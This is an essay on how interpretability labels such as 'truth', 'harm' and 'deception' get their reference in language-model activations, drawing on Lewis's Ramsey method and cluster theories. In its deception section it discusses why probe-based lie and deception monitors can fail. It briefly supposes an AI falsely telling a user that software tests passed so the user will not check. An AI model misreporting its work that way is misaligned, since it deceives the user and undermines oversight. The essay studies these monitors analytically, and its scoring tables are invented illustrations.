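# What fixes the reference of concepts in AI systems' internal representations

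## The question: what makes an internal pattern a representation of truth, harm or deception

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. Researchers look for patterns in that computation and give them labels such as "truth", "harm" or "deception". People who want to supervise AI systems hope to read these patterns directly, so that they depend less on what the systems say. But a label can be wrong, and it isn't obvious what would make it right. Philosophers of language have long asked the same question about words and thoughts, namely which facts make them about one thing and not another. An answer to that question is a theory of reference-fixing, which philosophers call "metasemantics".

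In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave language models from the LLaMA-2 family thousands of simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and recorded the numbers that the models computed at the end of each one. In the larger models, the true and false statements separated along a single line, which researchers now call a "truth direction". A line found with one set of statements often separated true from false statements on different subjects too. When Marks and Tegmark shifted the numbers along that line, the models tended to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. They concluded that sufficiently large language models represent truth.

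That may well be the right name. To see why anyone would doubt it, one needs to know roughly what these researchers measure.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model reads text in small pieces, called tokens, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. It does this through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token in the text. This list is called an *activation*, and we can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A *direction* is a line in that space, and an input's position along the line gives the input a score.

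A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property from activations. A linear probe does so with one direction. The simplest recipe takes the average activation over the true statements, μ⁺, and the average over the false ones, μ⁻, and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A new statement with activation x gets the score θ·x (after centring the data), and the probe classes it as true if the score is high enough. Other researchers fit the direction by logistic regression, as in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). Both methods require a person to label the training statements as true or false first.

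A successful probe shows that researchers can extract information from a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of refusals. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not yet that the model represents refusal there.

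The second tool is the *intervention*, in which researchers change an activation and observe how the output changes. Marks and Tegmark did this when they added θ to the activations of false statements. The two tools can give different results for the same pattern. *Among Us* (2025), a study of deception by language models in a game, reports two internal features that detect deception well, but manipulating them did not make the model lie less. Even a successful intervention shows only that a change at one place alters the output on the prompts tested, and other places may matter as much.

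With a probe, the researcher picks a concept and then looks for a direction that matches it. A *sparse autoencoder* finds directions first, and they are named afterwards. It is a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million directions, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One direction responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in text and in pictures, and others seemed related to lying or to flaws in computer code. A person or another language model names a direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Joshi and colleagues point out that a good description of this sort predicts when the direction will be active on new text,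 but does not show that the direction stands for the concept described.

### Rival properties

The statement "The city of Paris is in France" is true. It is also widely believed, easy to verify and likely to appear in text, and a human rater would approve of it. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" has none of these properties. A direction that tracked any one of the other properties would separate the two statements as well as one that tracked truth.

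Such a property is a *rival property*. R is a rival to the intended property T, relative to a set of test statements, if R and T agree on every statement in the set but disagree on some statement outside it. A probe's accuracy depends only on the statements in the set, so a probe that tracks R perfectly and one that tracks T perfectly have the same accuracy. Adding ten thousand more statements about cities will not separate the two probes, because only a statement on which R and T disagree can do so.

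Some rivals are easy to rule out this way. One is how likely the text is, which can differ from whether it is true when a statement is negated. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", the largest LLaMA-2 model rates "France" the most probable country, although the resulting statement is false. Marks and Tegmark found that probability and truth were negatively correlated across their negated statements, and that probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance there. Another weak rival is the wording alone. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier given only the words of a statement performs near chance on most of these datasets. In one transfer test it scored 0.50, where the probes on activations had scored 0.96 and 0.99.

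Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that, because they used only simple and uncontroversial statements, they cannot rule out that the direction represents "commonly believed" or "verifiable" rather than truth. Their interventions do not rule this out either. If the direction tracked common belief, and the network answered "TRUE" to whatever scored high on it, then raising a false statement's score would produce the answer "TRUE", just as it would if the direction tracked truth.

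How hard it is to distinguish truth from a rival property depends on the rival. Common belief is fairly easy to separate from truth, at least in principle, by including popular errors, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon. Verifiability is harder, because the test would need true statements that nobody can verify. Julius Caesar either had an even number of hairs on his head when he died or did not, so one of two statements about it is presumably true, but nobody can say which one to mark as true. Approval by a rater is harder still. The property "the person who marked these statements would call it true" matches every mark, because that person's judgments produced the marks. Where that person was mistaken, this property fits the data better than truth does. Any evidence against it would have to be something other than agreement with the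 marks.

Another rival interpretation comes from a theory of why truth directions exist. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false. The model came to separate the two kinds of text because distinguishing them helped it predict what followed. If large models acquire their truth directions in this way, the direction might track something more like "belongs with reliable text" than truth. The two would differ for a misprint in a careful encyclopaedia, where a false statement appears in reliable text.

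In philosophy, a *concept* is what lets a person think of things as true, or as harmful, and the word "true" expresses one such concept. *Reference* is the relation between a word, concept or internal state and the thing or property it is about. The *extension* of a concept is everything it applies to, so the extension of "true" includes every true statement, even those no one has tested a network on. Two concepts can have the same extension and still differ. In the standard example, every animal with a heart has kidneys, and vice versa, but having a heart is a different property from having kidneys. Rival properties, as defined here, don't share their whole extension, because they apply to the same items in the test set but differ on some items outside it.

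Many researchers use truth probes as lie detectors, and lie detectors as deception detectors. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, objects that this assumes lying and deception have the same extension. One can deceive by saying something misleading without saying anything false, and he found language models that reliably do so. Similarly, a direction labeled "harm" might track requests that would hurt somebody, requests that the model refuses, or violent vocabulary. A test set of bomb recipes and cake recipes can't distinguish these possibilities, because all three sort the recipes the same way.

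### Two questions about one label

Someone who asks whether a direction is "really" a truth direction might be asking either of two questions. The *labelling question* is which internal state, if any, we should apply the word "truth" to. The *content question* is what that internal state is about. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces some of the confusion to the word "feature", which researchers use both for a component inside the model and for the property in the input to which the component corresponds. Philosophers call the component the vehicle of a representation and the property its content.

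Deciding which internal pattern to label "truth", "harm" or "deception" does not settle what that pattern represents. Suppose an electrician has one sticker that says FIRE and an old alarm panel with a row of unmarked lights. One light is connected to the smoke detectors. It comes on in nearly every fire and starts the sprinklers, and no other light is nearly as good a match, so the electrician puts the sticker there. But the light could still indicate either fire or smoke. When someone burns toast and the light comes on, it has given a false alarm if it indicates fire, but it is correct if it indicates smoke.

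Suppose the electrician finds the manual, and it shows conclusively that the light indicates smoke. Whether the light should get the sticker still depends on what else is on the panel and how closely the sticker has to match what the light indicates. If there is a second light for heat, the sticker may belong on that one instead. If there isn't, "smoke" may be close enough, or it may be more honest to leave the sticker off.

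The same gap exists inside a network. Suppose researchers find one state that the network draws on whenever it answers a factual question, and nothing else in the network serves this purpose nearly as well. They have a decent case for calling it "truth", but it could represent either how things are or what the training text supports. The literature already uses the word in both ways. Marks and Tegmark use it to mean factuality. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) counts a statement φ as true for a model when P(φ | K) ≥ ζ, that is, when the probability of φ given K, the knowledge the model acquired in training, reaches some threshold ζ. If every book in the training data gives the same wrong date for a battle, the state will give that date a high score. This is an error if the state represents the facts, but not if it represents support in what the network has learned.

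What an internal state represents determines, among other things, when the network has got something wrong. Philosophers have tried to explain what fixes a state's content by appeal to what causes the state, what it is for, or the best overall interpretation of the system. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain why probes and interventions are not enough by themselves. Together they can show that a state carries information and that the network uses it, but a genuine representation must also be capable of being incorrect, which requires a standard of correctness that these methods don't supply.

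### Reading about deception and deceiving

With deception, representing the topic can also be confused with being in a state of deceiving. When a network processes a novel about a con artist who sells a bridge he does not own, some direction in the network may respond strongly to the swindle. "Deception" is then a fair name for the topic that direction represents, but the network is not deceiving anybody. Conversely, an AI system might tell its user that all the software tests passed when it never ran them, in order to keep the user from checking. The system may then be in a state of deceiving, even though the text is entirely about software.

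Templeton and colleagues warned, about their own results, that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. A system could presumably meet this definition by tracking what the listener believes, without representing the topic of deception at all. A direction for that topic might then be inactive while the system deceives someone, yet very active when it processes a crime novel.

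Training data make it hard to tell whether a probe detects the intent to deceive or the topic of deception. A common method has the model complete the same sentence twice, once under an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once under an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses prompts of this type and concludes that the resulting probes detect intent rather than patterns in the content. The evidence does suggest that the factual subject of the sentences matters little. But the instruction itself mentions deception, so a probe could be responding to that topic rather than to any intent.

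For truth and harm, too, processing text about a topic must be distinguished from having a related attitude or disposition. A system can read a toxicology textbook, which is about harm, without being disposed to poison anyone. Similarly, processing an essay on theories of truth is different from treating a particular sentence as true.

### What a wrong label costs

Suppose a company runs a health chatbot and blocks any answer that scores low on a "truth" direction, but the direction actually tracks what people would approve of. If the chatbot tells a user that antibiotics will clear up a cold, the answer will score high and pass, because many people believe it and it sounds helpful. An accurate but unwelcome answer may be blocked instead. These errors occur where opinion and fact differ, which is where a monitor would be most useful, and measuring accuracy on uncontroversial statements won't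 reveal them.

Something similar happens with real detectors. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained language models to judge whether they had lied. They measured how often a lie got a higher score than an honest answer, where 0.5 is chance. This figure rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but stayed at about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. The researchers suspect that the detectors had learned the surface form of each setting, such as how a model sounds when it agrees with a user. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested other detectors, including probes on activations, and concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

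A wrong label can also do damage beyond the monitor. If the company trains its chatbot to score higher on the "truth" direction, it will reward agreeable answers and record the higher scores as gains in truthfulness.

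## Reference fixed by core principles

Whether a direction should be labelled "truth" depends partly on what the word "truth" refers to. One answer is that it refers to whatever behaves as truth should, and that a fairly short list of principles describes this behaviour. The philosopher David Lewis turned this idea into an exact method. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis 1970) developed it for words that scientists introduce along with a new theory, and *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972) applied it to ordinary words for states of mind, such as "pain" and "belief". It is often called the Ramsey–Lewis method because both papers build on a logical device of Frank Ramsey's.

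### The detective's story

Lewis explains the method with a story about a murder. A detective gathers everyone in the drawing room and gives a long account of how Mr. Body died. Three people, X, Y and Z, conspired to kill him. Seventeen years ago, X was Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda. Last week, Y and Z met in a bar in Reading. At 11:17 on Tuesday night, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and seventeen minutes later X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room.

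The detective never explains who X, Y and Z are, and the listeners have not heard these names before, so all they know about X is what X did. Suppose they learn that the whole story is true if X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard, and that it is true of no other three people. They have to conclude that X is Plum. It would be strange to ask for further evidence, because "X" only ever meant "the one who did those things".

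The general method has four steps. The first is to join all the principles into one long sentence and mark the places where the new words occur:

T(t₁, …, tₙ)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the new words (in the story, "X", "Y" and "Z"), and T is the rest of the sentence. T must contain only words that people already understand. Lewis calls these the old terms and stresses that they can be of any kind, including terms for things that nobody can observe.

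The second step replaces each new word with a variable, which gives T(x₁, …, xₙ). This is a description with blanks in it, and some groups of things satisfy it while others don't. The third step is to claim that at least one group does:

there are x₁, …, xₙ such that T(x₁, …, xₙ)

This is the *Ramsey sentence*. It contains none of the new words, but any consequence of the original sentence that uses only old words also follows from it. The detective could have explained the murder just as well by beginning "There are three people who conspired to murder Mr. Body" and continuing from there.

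In the last step the new words become names for the members of the one group that fits:

t = the unique x such that T(x)

where t is short for the whole list of new words and x for the whole list of variables. If no group fits, the new words name nothing, like "the moon of Venus". Lewis gives the same verdict if two groups fit equally well, since "the moon of Mars" doesn't name anything either when Mars has two. He also allows that a group may fit well enough if the detective has made one small mistake, say about the time when Y went to the attic.

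This definition doesn't assume that anything fits the description. Chemists once introduced the word "phlogiston" for a substance that burning things give off. No substance behaves as they described, so the word names nothing, although we know what it would have named if they had been right. Similarly, researchers can define a "truth direction" by a list of principles without assuming that any network has one.

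### The same steps for "true"

Four principles about truth will do for an illustration:

- Negation: a statement and its negation differ in truth value, so exactly one of them is true.
- Conjunction: "p and q" is true just when p is true and q is true.
- Disquotation: "p" is true just when p. For example, "Snow is white" is true just when snow is white.
- Belief: belief aims at truth, so a belief is mistaken if what the person believes is not true.

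Joining these gives the sentence T(true). Replacing "is true" with "has X" and claiming that something fits gives the Ramsey sentence:

There is a property X that meets four conditions for all statements p and q. Exactly one of p and not-p has X. "p and q" has X if and only if p and q both have X. "p" has X if and only if p. A belief in p is mistaken if p lacks X.

Truth is then the one property that fits, provided there is one.

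Testing wrong candidates shows what each principle contributes. Falsehood satisfies the negation principle, since exactly one of a statement and its negation is false. But it fails the conjunction principle, because "Paris is in France and Denver is in Vietnam" is false although only one of its parts is. "True in the fantasy" satisfies both principles if the fantasy is consistent and settles every question, even if it puts Denver in Vietnam. There are 2ⁿ consistent ways to settle n independent basic statements, so ten such statements about cities leave 1,024 candidates. The disquotation principle leaves only one, because under it "Denver is in Vietnam" can have X only if Denver is in Vietnam.

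Crispin Wright shows in *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism* (2001) that a version of the negation principle follows from disquotation. Roughly, disquotation implies that "not-p" is true just when not-p. It also implies that "p" is true just when p, so not-p holds just when "p" is not true. Therefore "not-p" is true just when "p" is not true. A similar argument yields the conjunction principle.

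Negation and conjunction are still worth listing separately, because one can check them without knowing the facts. Nobody can say whether the statement "Julius Caesar died with an even number of hairs" is true, but anyone can check whether a candidate applies to exactly one of that statement and its negation. Wright uses the negation principle in this way to separate truth from *warrant*, which a statement has when the available evidence entitles someone to assert it. Often neither a statement nor its negation has warrant, because there is no evidence either way, although one of them should be true. The same test excludes the rival property "verifiable".

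The belief principle connects truth with a state of mind, which matters to anyone who hopes to find that state inside a network. It doesn't help decide which statements are true, because disquotation already determines that.

### Defining several words at once

The belief principle may look circular. If belief is the state that aims at truth, and truth is what belief aims at, then someone who understands neither word seems unable to use one to understand the other.

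The Ramsey–Lewis method avoids this problem by replacing both words at once. The equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 define each number partly through the other, but only 7 and 3 satisfy both. We can likewise treat truth and belief as two unknowns, with X for truth and Y for belief. One principle about belief won't be enough, since sincere assertions, like beliefs, are mistaken if they aren't true. So we might add that beliefs combine with desires to cause actions, which brings in a third variable, Z, for desire. Nolan's *Platitudes and Metaphysics* (2009) sketches how such a definition of belief and desire might begin, with two kinds of thing that both have content and together tend to cause rational behaviour. "Content" and "behaviour" remain as old terms.

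Lewis doesn't object to circles of this sort. He thinks it could be correct to define the sensation of red as the state that red things cause in good light, and also correct to define red as the property that causes that sensation. Someone who knew neither term couldn't learn both from these definitions alone, but Lewis sees no reason to think that makes either definition wrong.

The method needs some old terms that already refer to something. If we replaced every term with a variable, the only requirement left would be that some things stand in some relations to one another, which is hardly a requirement. So the method uses the reference of old terms to fix the reference of new ones, and the reference of the old terms must be fixed in some other way. *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms* distinguishes this account from another that Lewis gave, which explains meaning through how people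 use their language.

With truth, the old terms make up nearly the whole language, because any statement can take the place of p in the disquotation principle. Wright suspects that this is circular. To understand the statement that there is no life on Mars, he argues, one must already grasp that it could be wrong even when all the evidence supports it, which requires grasping something very like truth. He is arguing against deflationism, the view that there is nothing more to say about truth than the disquotation principle and its close relatives. Lewis can reply that he requires people only to understand the old terms, which they can do without being able to analyse them. This seems good enough for fixing what "true" refers to, though not for explaining truth to somebody who had no grasp of it.

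### Roles and what fills them

The principles describe a *role*, which is a pattern of relations to other things. Whatever stands in those relations fills the role. It is easy to confuse the role with the thing that fills it, because we often know the role long before we know what that thing is.

*How to Define Theoretical Terms* gives the example of hormones. Biologists might first posit a hormone as the substance, whatever it is, that certain cells release under certain conditions and that regulates certain chemical reactions. At this stage they know its role and nothing about its composition. Later, biochemists may find that one particular compound does all this and that the gland secretes nothing else. It follows that the hormone is that compound. Lewis hoped that scientists would someday identify states of mind with states of the brain by the same argument:

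Mental state M is by definition whatever fills role R. Physiologists have found that neural state N is what fills role R. Mental state M is therefore neural state N.

Lewis argued that an identity of this kind follows from the two premises, whereas many philosophers of science had thought that researchers accept it because it makes their overall theory simpler. On this view, people who dispute a label for an internal state must disagree about either the role or the evidence that the state fills it.

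Different things can fill the same role in different systems. Lewis accepted that the neural state that fills the role of pain might vary between species, and he took "pain" to name whichever state fills it in each species. By the same reasoning, the label "truth" could name one direction in one language model, a different direction in another, and something other than a direction in a third.

A property of statements fills the role of "true", and "Paris is in France" has that property because of where Paris is. No direction in a network is that property, so asking whether a direction fills a truth-like role first requires rewriting the principles as conditions on the scores the direction assigns. For instance, a statement and its negation should not both score high.

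### Where the principles come from

The method can only be as good as its list of principles. For words about the mind, Lewis would include only platitudes that are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. He reasoned that the meanings of our words are common knowledge, so whatever gives them those meanings must be too. He admitted that he had not tested his working hypothesis that words for mental states get their meaning this way. The only evidence he offered was that so many philosophers had found it plausible to define mental states through behaviour.

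Frank Jackson, in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), also starts from what ordinary users of a word take for granted. Majeed, in *Why the Canberra plan won’t help you do serious metaphysics*, describes the aim as making mysterious phenomena less mysterious by finding a place for them in the natural world. We use conceptual analysis to work out what we are looking for, and then science to find out whether it exists. One risk is that nothing fits the concept. Nolan reports that Jackson believes our ordinary concept of being the same person over time requires some extra fact, beyond any continuity of body or mind, and that this fact never obtains. Jackson therefore recommends that we use a similar concept instead. Ordinary commonplaces about belief or deception might likewise demand something that no network has, or even that no human has.

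Wright admits only principles that people can recognise as true by reflection alone. Wright (1998), *Truth*, lists seven such principles about truth. To believe something is to take it to be true, and to assert it is to present it as true. Some truths may be unknowable to a given thinker, or perhaps to anyone. If a statement can be true or false, so can its negation and the conjunctions that contain it. A true statement corresponds to how things are. A statement can be true without being justified, and justified without being true. What is true at one time is true at all times. Truth doesn't come in degrees.

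This list only partly overlaps with the four principles above. It doesn't include "belief aims at truth", though it includes the similar claim that to believe something is to believe it true. Its entry on conjunctions is weaker than the conjunction principle because it leaves open when a conjunction is true. The claim that truth doesn't come in degrees raises a question about truth directions, since positions along a line do come in degrees. Researchers might answer that a statement counts as true when its position is above some threshold, or that the position measures the network's confidence.

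Wright also requires less of his list of principles than Lewis, who needs his to single out one thing. Wright allows different properties to satisfy the principles in different areas of thought, so truth can consist in different things in those areas. In arithmetic, truth might consist in following from the axioms, while a statement about a coffee cup's location is true because of where the cup is.

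For technical words, the natural people to ask are the experts. It takes a biologist to say what role a hormone should play. But someone has to decide which community counts. Nolan gives the example of "luck out", which means to be lucky in North America but to run out of luck in Britain and Australia. A list that combined both groups' commonplaces would describe something impossible. Ordinary speakers and AI researchers may well have different lists for "deception", and different internal states might then satisfy them.

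Philosophers also differ over how much to put on a list. The strictest lists include only what a person must accept to count as understanding the word, while the most generous include almost everything that people believe about the subject. By a generous standard, it is a platitude that people's noses are usually smaller than their feet, though hardly anyone would call this part of the meaning of "nose". *How to Define Theoretical Terms* points out that strengthening a theory makes it less likely that several things will satisfy it, but more likely that nothing will.

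### The objection that any principle can be revised

W. V. Quine argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that there is no sharp line between statements that are true because of what words mean and statements that are true because of how the world is. He also argued that when our beliefs conflict with experience, we can resolve the conflict by giving up any of them, including the laws of logic. If he was right, no principle is protected from revision in the way a word's definition would have to be. Someone who gives up a principle about truth may have changed their mind about truth without starting to talk about something else.

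The principles about truth give this objection a good deal of support. The disquotation principle implies that the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", is true just when it is not true, which is a contradiction. Without restrictions, then, the four principles are inconsistent, and no property satisfies them all. Most philosophers conclude from this that one of the principles needs a restriction, not that nothing is true, but they disagree about which principle to restrict.

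The negation principle has critics too. Some philosophers hold that a statement is true only if evidence for it is available. Suppose there is no evidence that Caesar had an even number of hairs. On their view it is not true that he did, so by the negation principle it is true that he did not, and there must be evidence for that, which is hard to believe. Wright shows that these philosophers can avoid this conclusion by giving up the law of excluded middle, according to which every statement either holds or does not. They can then keep the claim that "not-p" is true just when "p" is not true, without insisting that either "p" or "not-p" must be true. This view is unusual, but it still seems to be about truth.

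Lewis has a reply. He suggests that we define a word by a cluster of principles, so that it refers to whatever satisfies most of them. Write N, C, D and B for negation, conjunction, disquotation and belief, and let "most" mean at least three. The defining condition is then:

(N and C and D) or (N and C and B) or (N and D and B) or (C and D and B)

A philosopher who rejects the negation principle can still satisfy the last of these conditions, and so still be talking about truth. Any single principle can be revised. The meaning of the word "truth" implies only that either there is no such thing as truth or most of these principles hold.

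A definition can also make some principles compulsory and require only that most of the others be true, but Lewis's own example shows that this could have drastic consequences. Suppose the definition requires that nobody ever believes they are in pain when they aren't. If someone then had a brain state that normally plays the role of that belief, without the state that normally plays the role of pain, they would have neither the belief nor the pain. They would have no mental states at all, because Lewis defines all of these states together.

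The cluster reply leaves it unclear how to count the principles a property satisfies. In ordinary logic, the negation and conjunction principles follow from disquotation, so a property that satisfies disquotation satisfies all three, though arguably they should count as one. Dividing the list differently would change the total. The obvious remedy is to give the principles different weights, but Nolan says that doing so is closer to an art than a science.

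A follower of Quine could also ask why the claim that most of the principles hold should itself be immune to revision. People might discover that most of what they believed about something was wrong, even though they had been talking about it all along, as Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued for names and for words such as "gold". Nolan points out that the method does not require any claim about meaning. If we believe a set of principles about whales, and find that exactly one property fits them, we can conclude that this property is what it is to be a whale. This argument requires only that the principles are mostly true, so it works however the word "whale" got its reference.

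But this has a drawback, as Nolan acknowledges. If the principles merely happen to be true, we can use them to say what belief is in the cases we know about, but much less about what it could be in others. Language models are one of these other cases, because our commonplaces about belief come from people who had only met humans and animals. Suppose a network has states that track how things are but no desires for them to combine with. These states are not beliefs if it is part of the meaning of "belief" that beliefs and desires together cause actions, but they might be if that is only a fact about the believers we have known so far.

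## How well a candidate must satisfy the principles

Commonplaces can be false. People long took it for granted that a straight line is the shortest path between two points and that straight lines obey Euclid's geometry. According to general relativity, the shortest paths through physical space do not quite obey it, so nothing there fits both commonplaces. The four principles for truth are inconsistent because of the liar sentence, unless we restrict one of them. Any direction in a network will also make some mistakes. If it gives a high score to exactly one of a statement and its negation in 97 pairs out of 100, it still violates the negation principle in the other three. If we required perfect satisfaction, "straight line" and "true" would have no referents, and we would probably have to reject every direction in every network.

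### Lewis on near misses

Lewis allowed for near misses from the beginning. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, he called something a *near-realisation* of a theory if it doesn't fit the theory as stated but does fit a slightly weakened or corrected version. For example, if the detective's story puts the attic visit at 11:17 but Peacock went at 11:37, then Plum, Peacock and Mustard are a near-realisation of the story.

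At this stage Lewis hoped to handle such cases by weakening the theory. If T is the detective's story, a weaker story, T′, might say only that Y went to the attic at some time between eleven and midnight. Peacock fits that perfectly, so "Y" can get its referent from T′, and the claim about 11:17 becomes a further hypothesis about Y that happens to be false. This explains how someone can be wrong about a thing while still talking about it. But all the near-realisations of T, and nothing else, must fit T′, so nobody can write T′ down without first deciding what counts as near. T′ also can't rank near-realisations, because two groups of suspects that come close to fitting T both fit T′, even if one comes much closer.

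Two years later Lewis gave a rule that does rank them. The new terms name the members of the nearest realisation, if it is near enough and no other is equally near. He didn't say how to measure nearness, and remarked that the notion of a near-realisation is "hard to analyze, but easy to understand". He set the complication aside for simplicity, although he thought that scientific theories are often nearly true of something and rarely exactly true.

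Lewis later made imperfect fit part of his account of analysis, in *Reduction of Mind*. We may discover what a thing would need to deserve a name perfectly, but something that falls short may still deserve the name well enough, and sometimes nothing could deserve it perfectly. He called this "semantic satisficing", after the economists' word for settling for an option that is good enough. He also accepted that our use of a word leaves it partly undecided how good is good enough. His example is "dephlogisticated air", which eighteenth-century chemists used for a gas in which things burn unusually well. That gas is oxygen, but the name implies that it is air without its phlogiston, and phlogiston does not exist. Lewis supposed it to be indeterminate whether the name refers to oxygen or to nothing.

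In *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, Hao instead argues that a description of what causes certain effects can remain exactly true when theories change, if it includes the relevant experimental conditions. For example, "the gas that collects when we heat this red powder, and that makes a candle flare up" might be exactly true of oxygen, whatever the chemist believes about phlogiston. Such a description doesn't need a generous standard of fit. It's less clear that this approach would help with a word like "truth", because a state could cause all the readings in a particular experiment and still track common belief rather than truth.

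### Clusters and partial reference

Philosophers had already proposed a loose standard for people's names. In 1958 John Searle asked whether names are logically connected with characteristics of the things they name, and answered "yes, in a loose sort of way" (quoted in *Searle on Analyticity, Necessity*, 2012). For "Aristotle", the characteristics might include having taught Alexander the Great, having written the *Metaphysics* and having been born in Stagira. On the *cluster theory*, which philosophers usually associate with Searle, Aristotle need not have all of them. If historians found that somebody else had taught Alexander, they would be surprised to learn this about Aristotle, but they wouldn't infer that he never existed.

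This could mean that a name refers to whoever fits most of the descriptions, or that it refers to whoever fits them best. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, describes the view in the second way. The two readings give different results if, for example, one man fits four descriptions out of ten and nobody else fits more than one. He is the best fit, but he doesn't fit most of them.

Hartry Field studied a word that two things fit about equally well. Newtonian physicists believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and also that its mass is the same for every observer. In relativity, no single quantity makes both of these true. *Relativistic mass* times velocity gives the momentum, but a body has more relativistic mass for an observer whom it passes at a higher speed. *Proper mass*, or rest mass, is the same for every observer, but proper mass times velocity gives too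 little momentum. If the body moves at speed v and the speed of light is c, then:

relativistic mass = proper mass / √(1 − v²/c²)

At 60 per cent of the speed of light, an object's relativistic mass is 1.25 times its proper mass. For an airliner the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, so Newtonians had no reason to distinguish them.

In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Field held that the Newtonians' word "mass" does not determinately refer to either proper mass or relativistic mass, and that we should regard it as partially referring to both (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He called this *partial denotation*. A sentence is then true if it is true on both readings, and false if it is false on both. "Jupiter has more mass than Mars" is true on both readings. "A body's mass is the same for every observer" is true of proper mass but false of relativistic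 mass, so it is neither true nor false.

This treatment of ties is more lenient than Lewis's early rule, under which a word with tied candidates refers to nothing. Lewis later followed Field and was inclined to call such a word ambiguous. The difference would matter for a label such as "the truth direction". If two directions fit the label equally well, the early rule implies that researchers who use it are talking about nothing. On Field's view, they can still use it to say something true, as long as what they say is true of both directions.

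### Weights, thresholds and margins

Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, objects that Lewis's cluster of "most" principles gives them all the same importance. It also sets an oddly exact pass mark, if "most" means more than half. He suggests that a candidate should instead earn a score, to which the more important principles contribute more, and that it qualifies as the referent if its score is reasonably high. He gives no formula, but the simplest is a weighted average:

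S(c) = w₁s₁(c) + w₂s₂(c) + … + wₙsₙ(c)

Here s₁(c) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well candidate c satisfies principle 1, and so on for the other principles. The *weights* w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. (Loss functions, the quantities that researchers minimise when they train a network, can measure fit in reverse.)

Anyone who uses such a score must also choose a *threshold*, the lowest score that is good enough. Without one, a term would refer to the best candidate however low its score, and "phlogiston" would refer to whichever substance best fit the chemists' description. It may turn out that no internal state satisfies the concept of harm well enough.

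The *margin* is the lead that the best candidate must have over every other. Lewis's 1972 rule requires only that there is no tie, so any lead is enough. A larger margin makes sense if the scores contain measurement error. Even with perfect measurements, it would be surprising if a lead of 0.001 settled what a word refers to.

Finally, some principles may be indispensable, like the compulsory ones that Lewis allowed. In a scoring system, an indispensable principle has its own minimum score. This differs from giving the principle a large weight, because a candidate that falls below the minimum can't make up for it with high scores on other principles.

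These choices give three verdicts. The word has one referent if the best candidate meets every minimum, reaches the threshold and leads by the margin. If the best candidate does all this except lead by the margin, reference is indeterminate between it and its close competitors. If no candidate both meets every minimum and reaches the threshold, the word refers to nothing in the system.

### An invented example with two candidates

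Suppose researchers want to know which state in a network, if any, deserves the label "truth". They test two candidates against four principles. Accuracy is how often a candidate correctly separates true from false statements about settled facts. The negation score is how often it marks exactly one of a statement and its negation as true. Success in new domains is its accuracy on subjects absent from the data that the researchers used to find it. Influence is how often the network's answer changes as expected when they intervene on the candidate. All the numbers are invented:

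| Principle | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on settled facts | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Behaviour under negation | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Success in new domains | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Influence on output | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The candidates hardly differ on accuracy and negation. B is much better on unfamiliar subjects, and A has more influence on the network's output. With equal weights, B leads 0.75 to 0.7375. If influence gets a weight of 0.4 and the other principles get 0.2 each, A leads 0.69 to 0.66. A also leads if we judge each candidate by its worst score, which is 0.50 for A and 0.30 for B.

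If we add a threshold of 0.7, both candidates pass with equal weights. B is then the referent if any lead is enough, but reference is indeterminate if the required margin is 0.05. With the extra weight on influence, neither candidate passes, so the label refers to nothing in this network, although A is still the better candidate.

A small change in one principle's weight can produce every verdict. In the next table, the threshold is 0.7, the margin is 0.01, and the other three principles share the remaining weight equally.

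| Weight on influence | Score of A | Score of B | Referent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.738 | 0.750 | B |
| 0.30 | 0.722 | 0.720 | indeterminate between A and B |
| 0.35 | 0.706 | 0.690 | A |
| 0.40 | 0.690 | 0.660 | none |

The reason becomes clear if we subtract A's score from B's. Writing a, n, d and i for the weights on accuracy, negation, new domains and influence, B's lead is:

0.25d + 0.02n − 0.02a − 0.20i

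If accuracy and negation have equal weights, their terms cancel, and B wins whenever d is more than 0.8 times i. The disagreement about which state is "truth" is then about how much working on new subjects matters compared with being used by the network.

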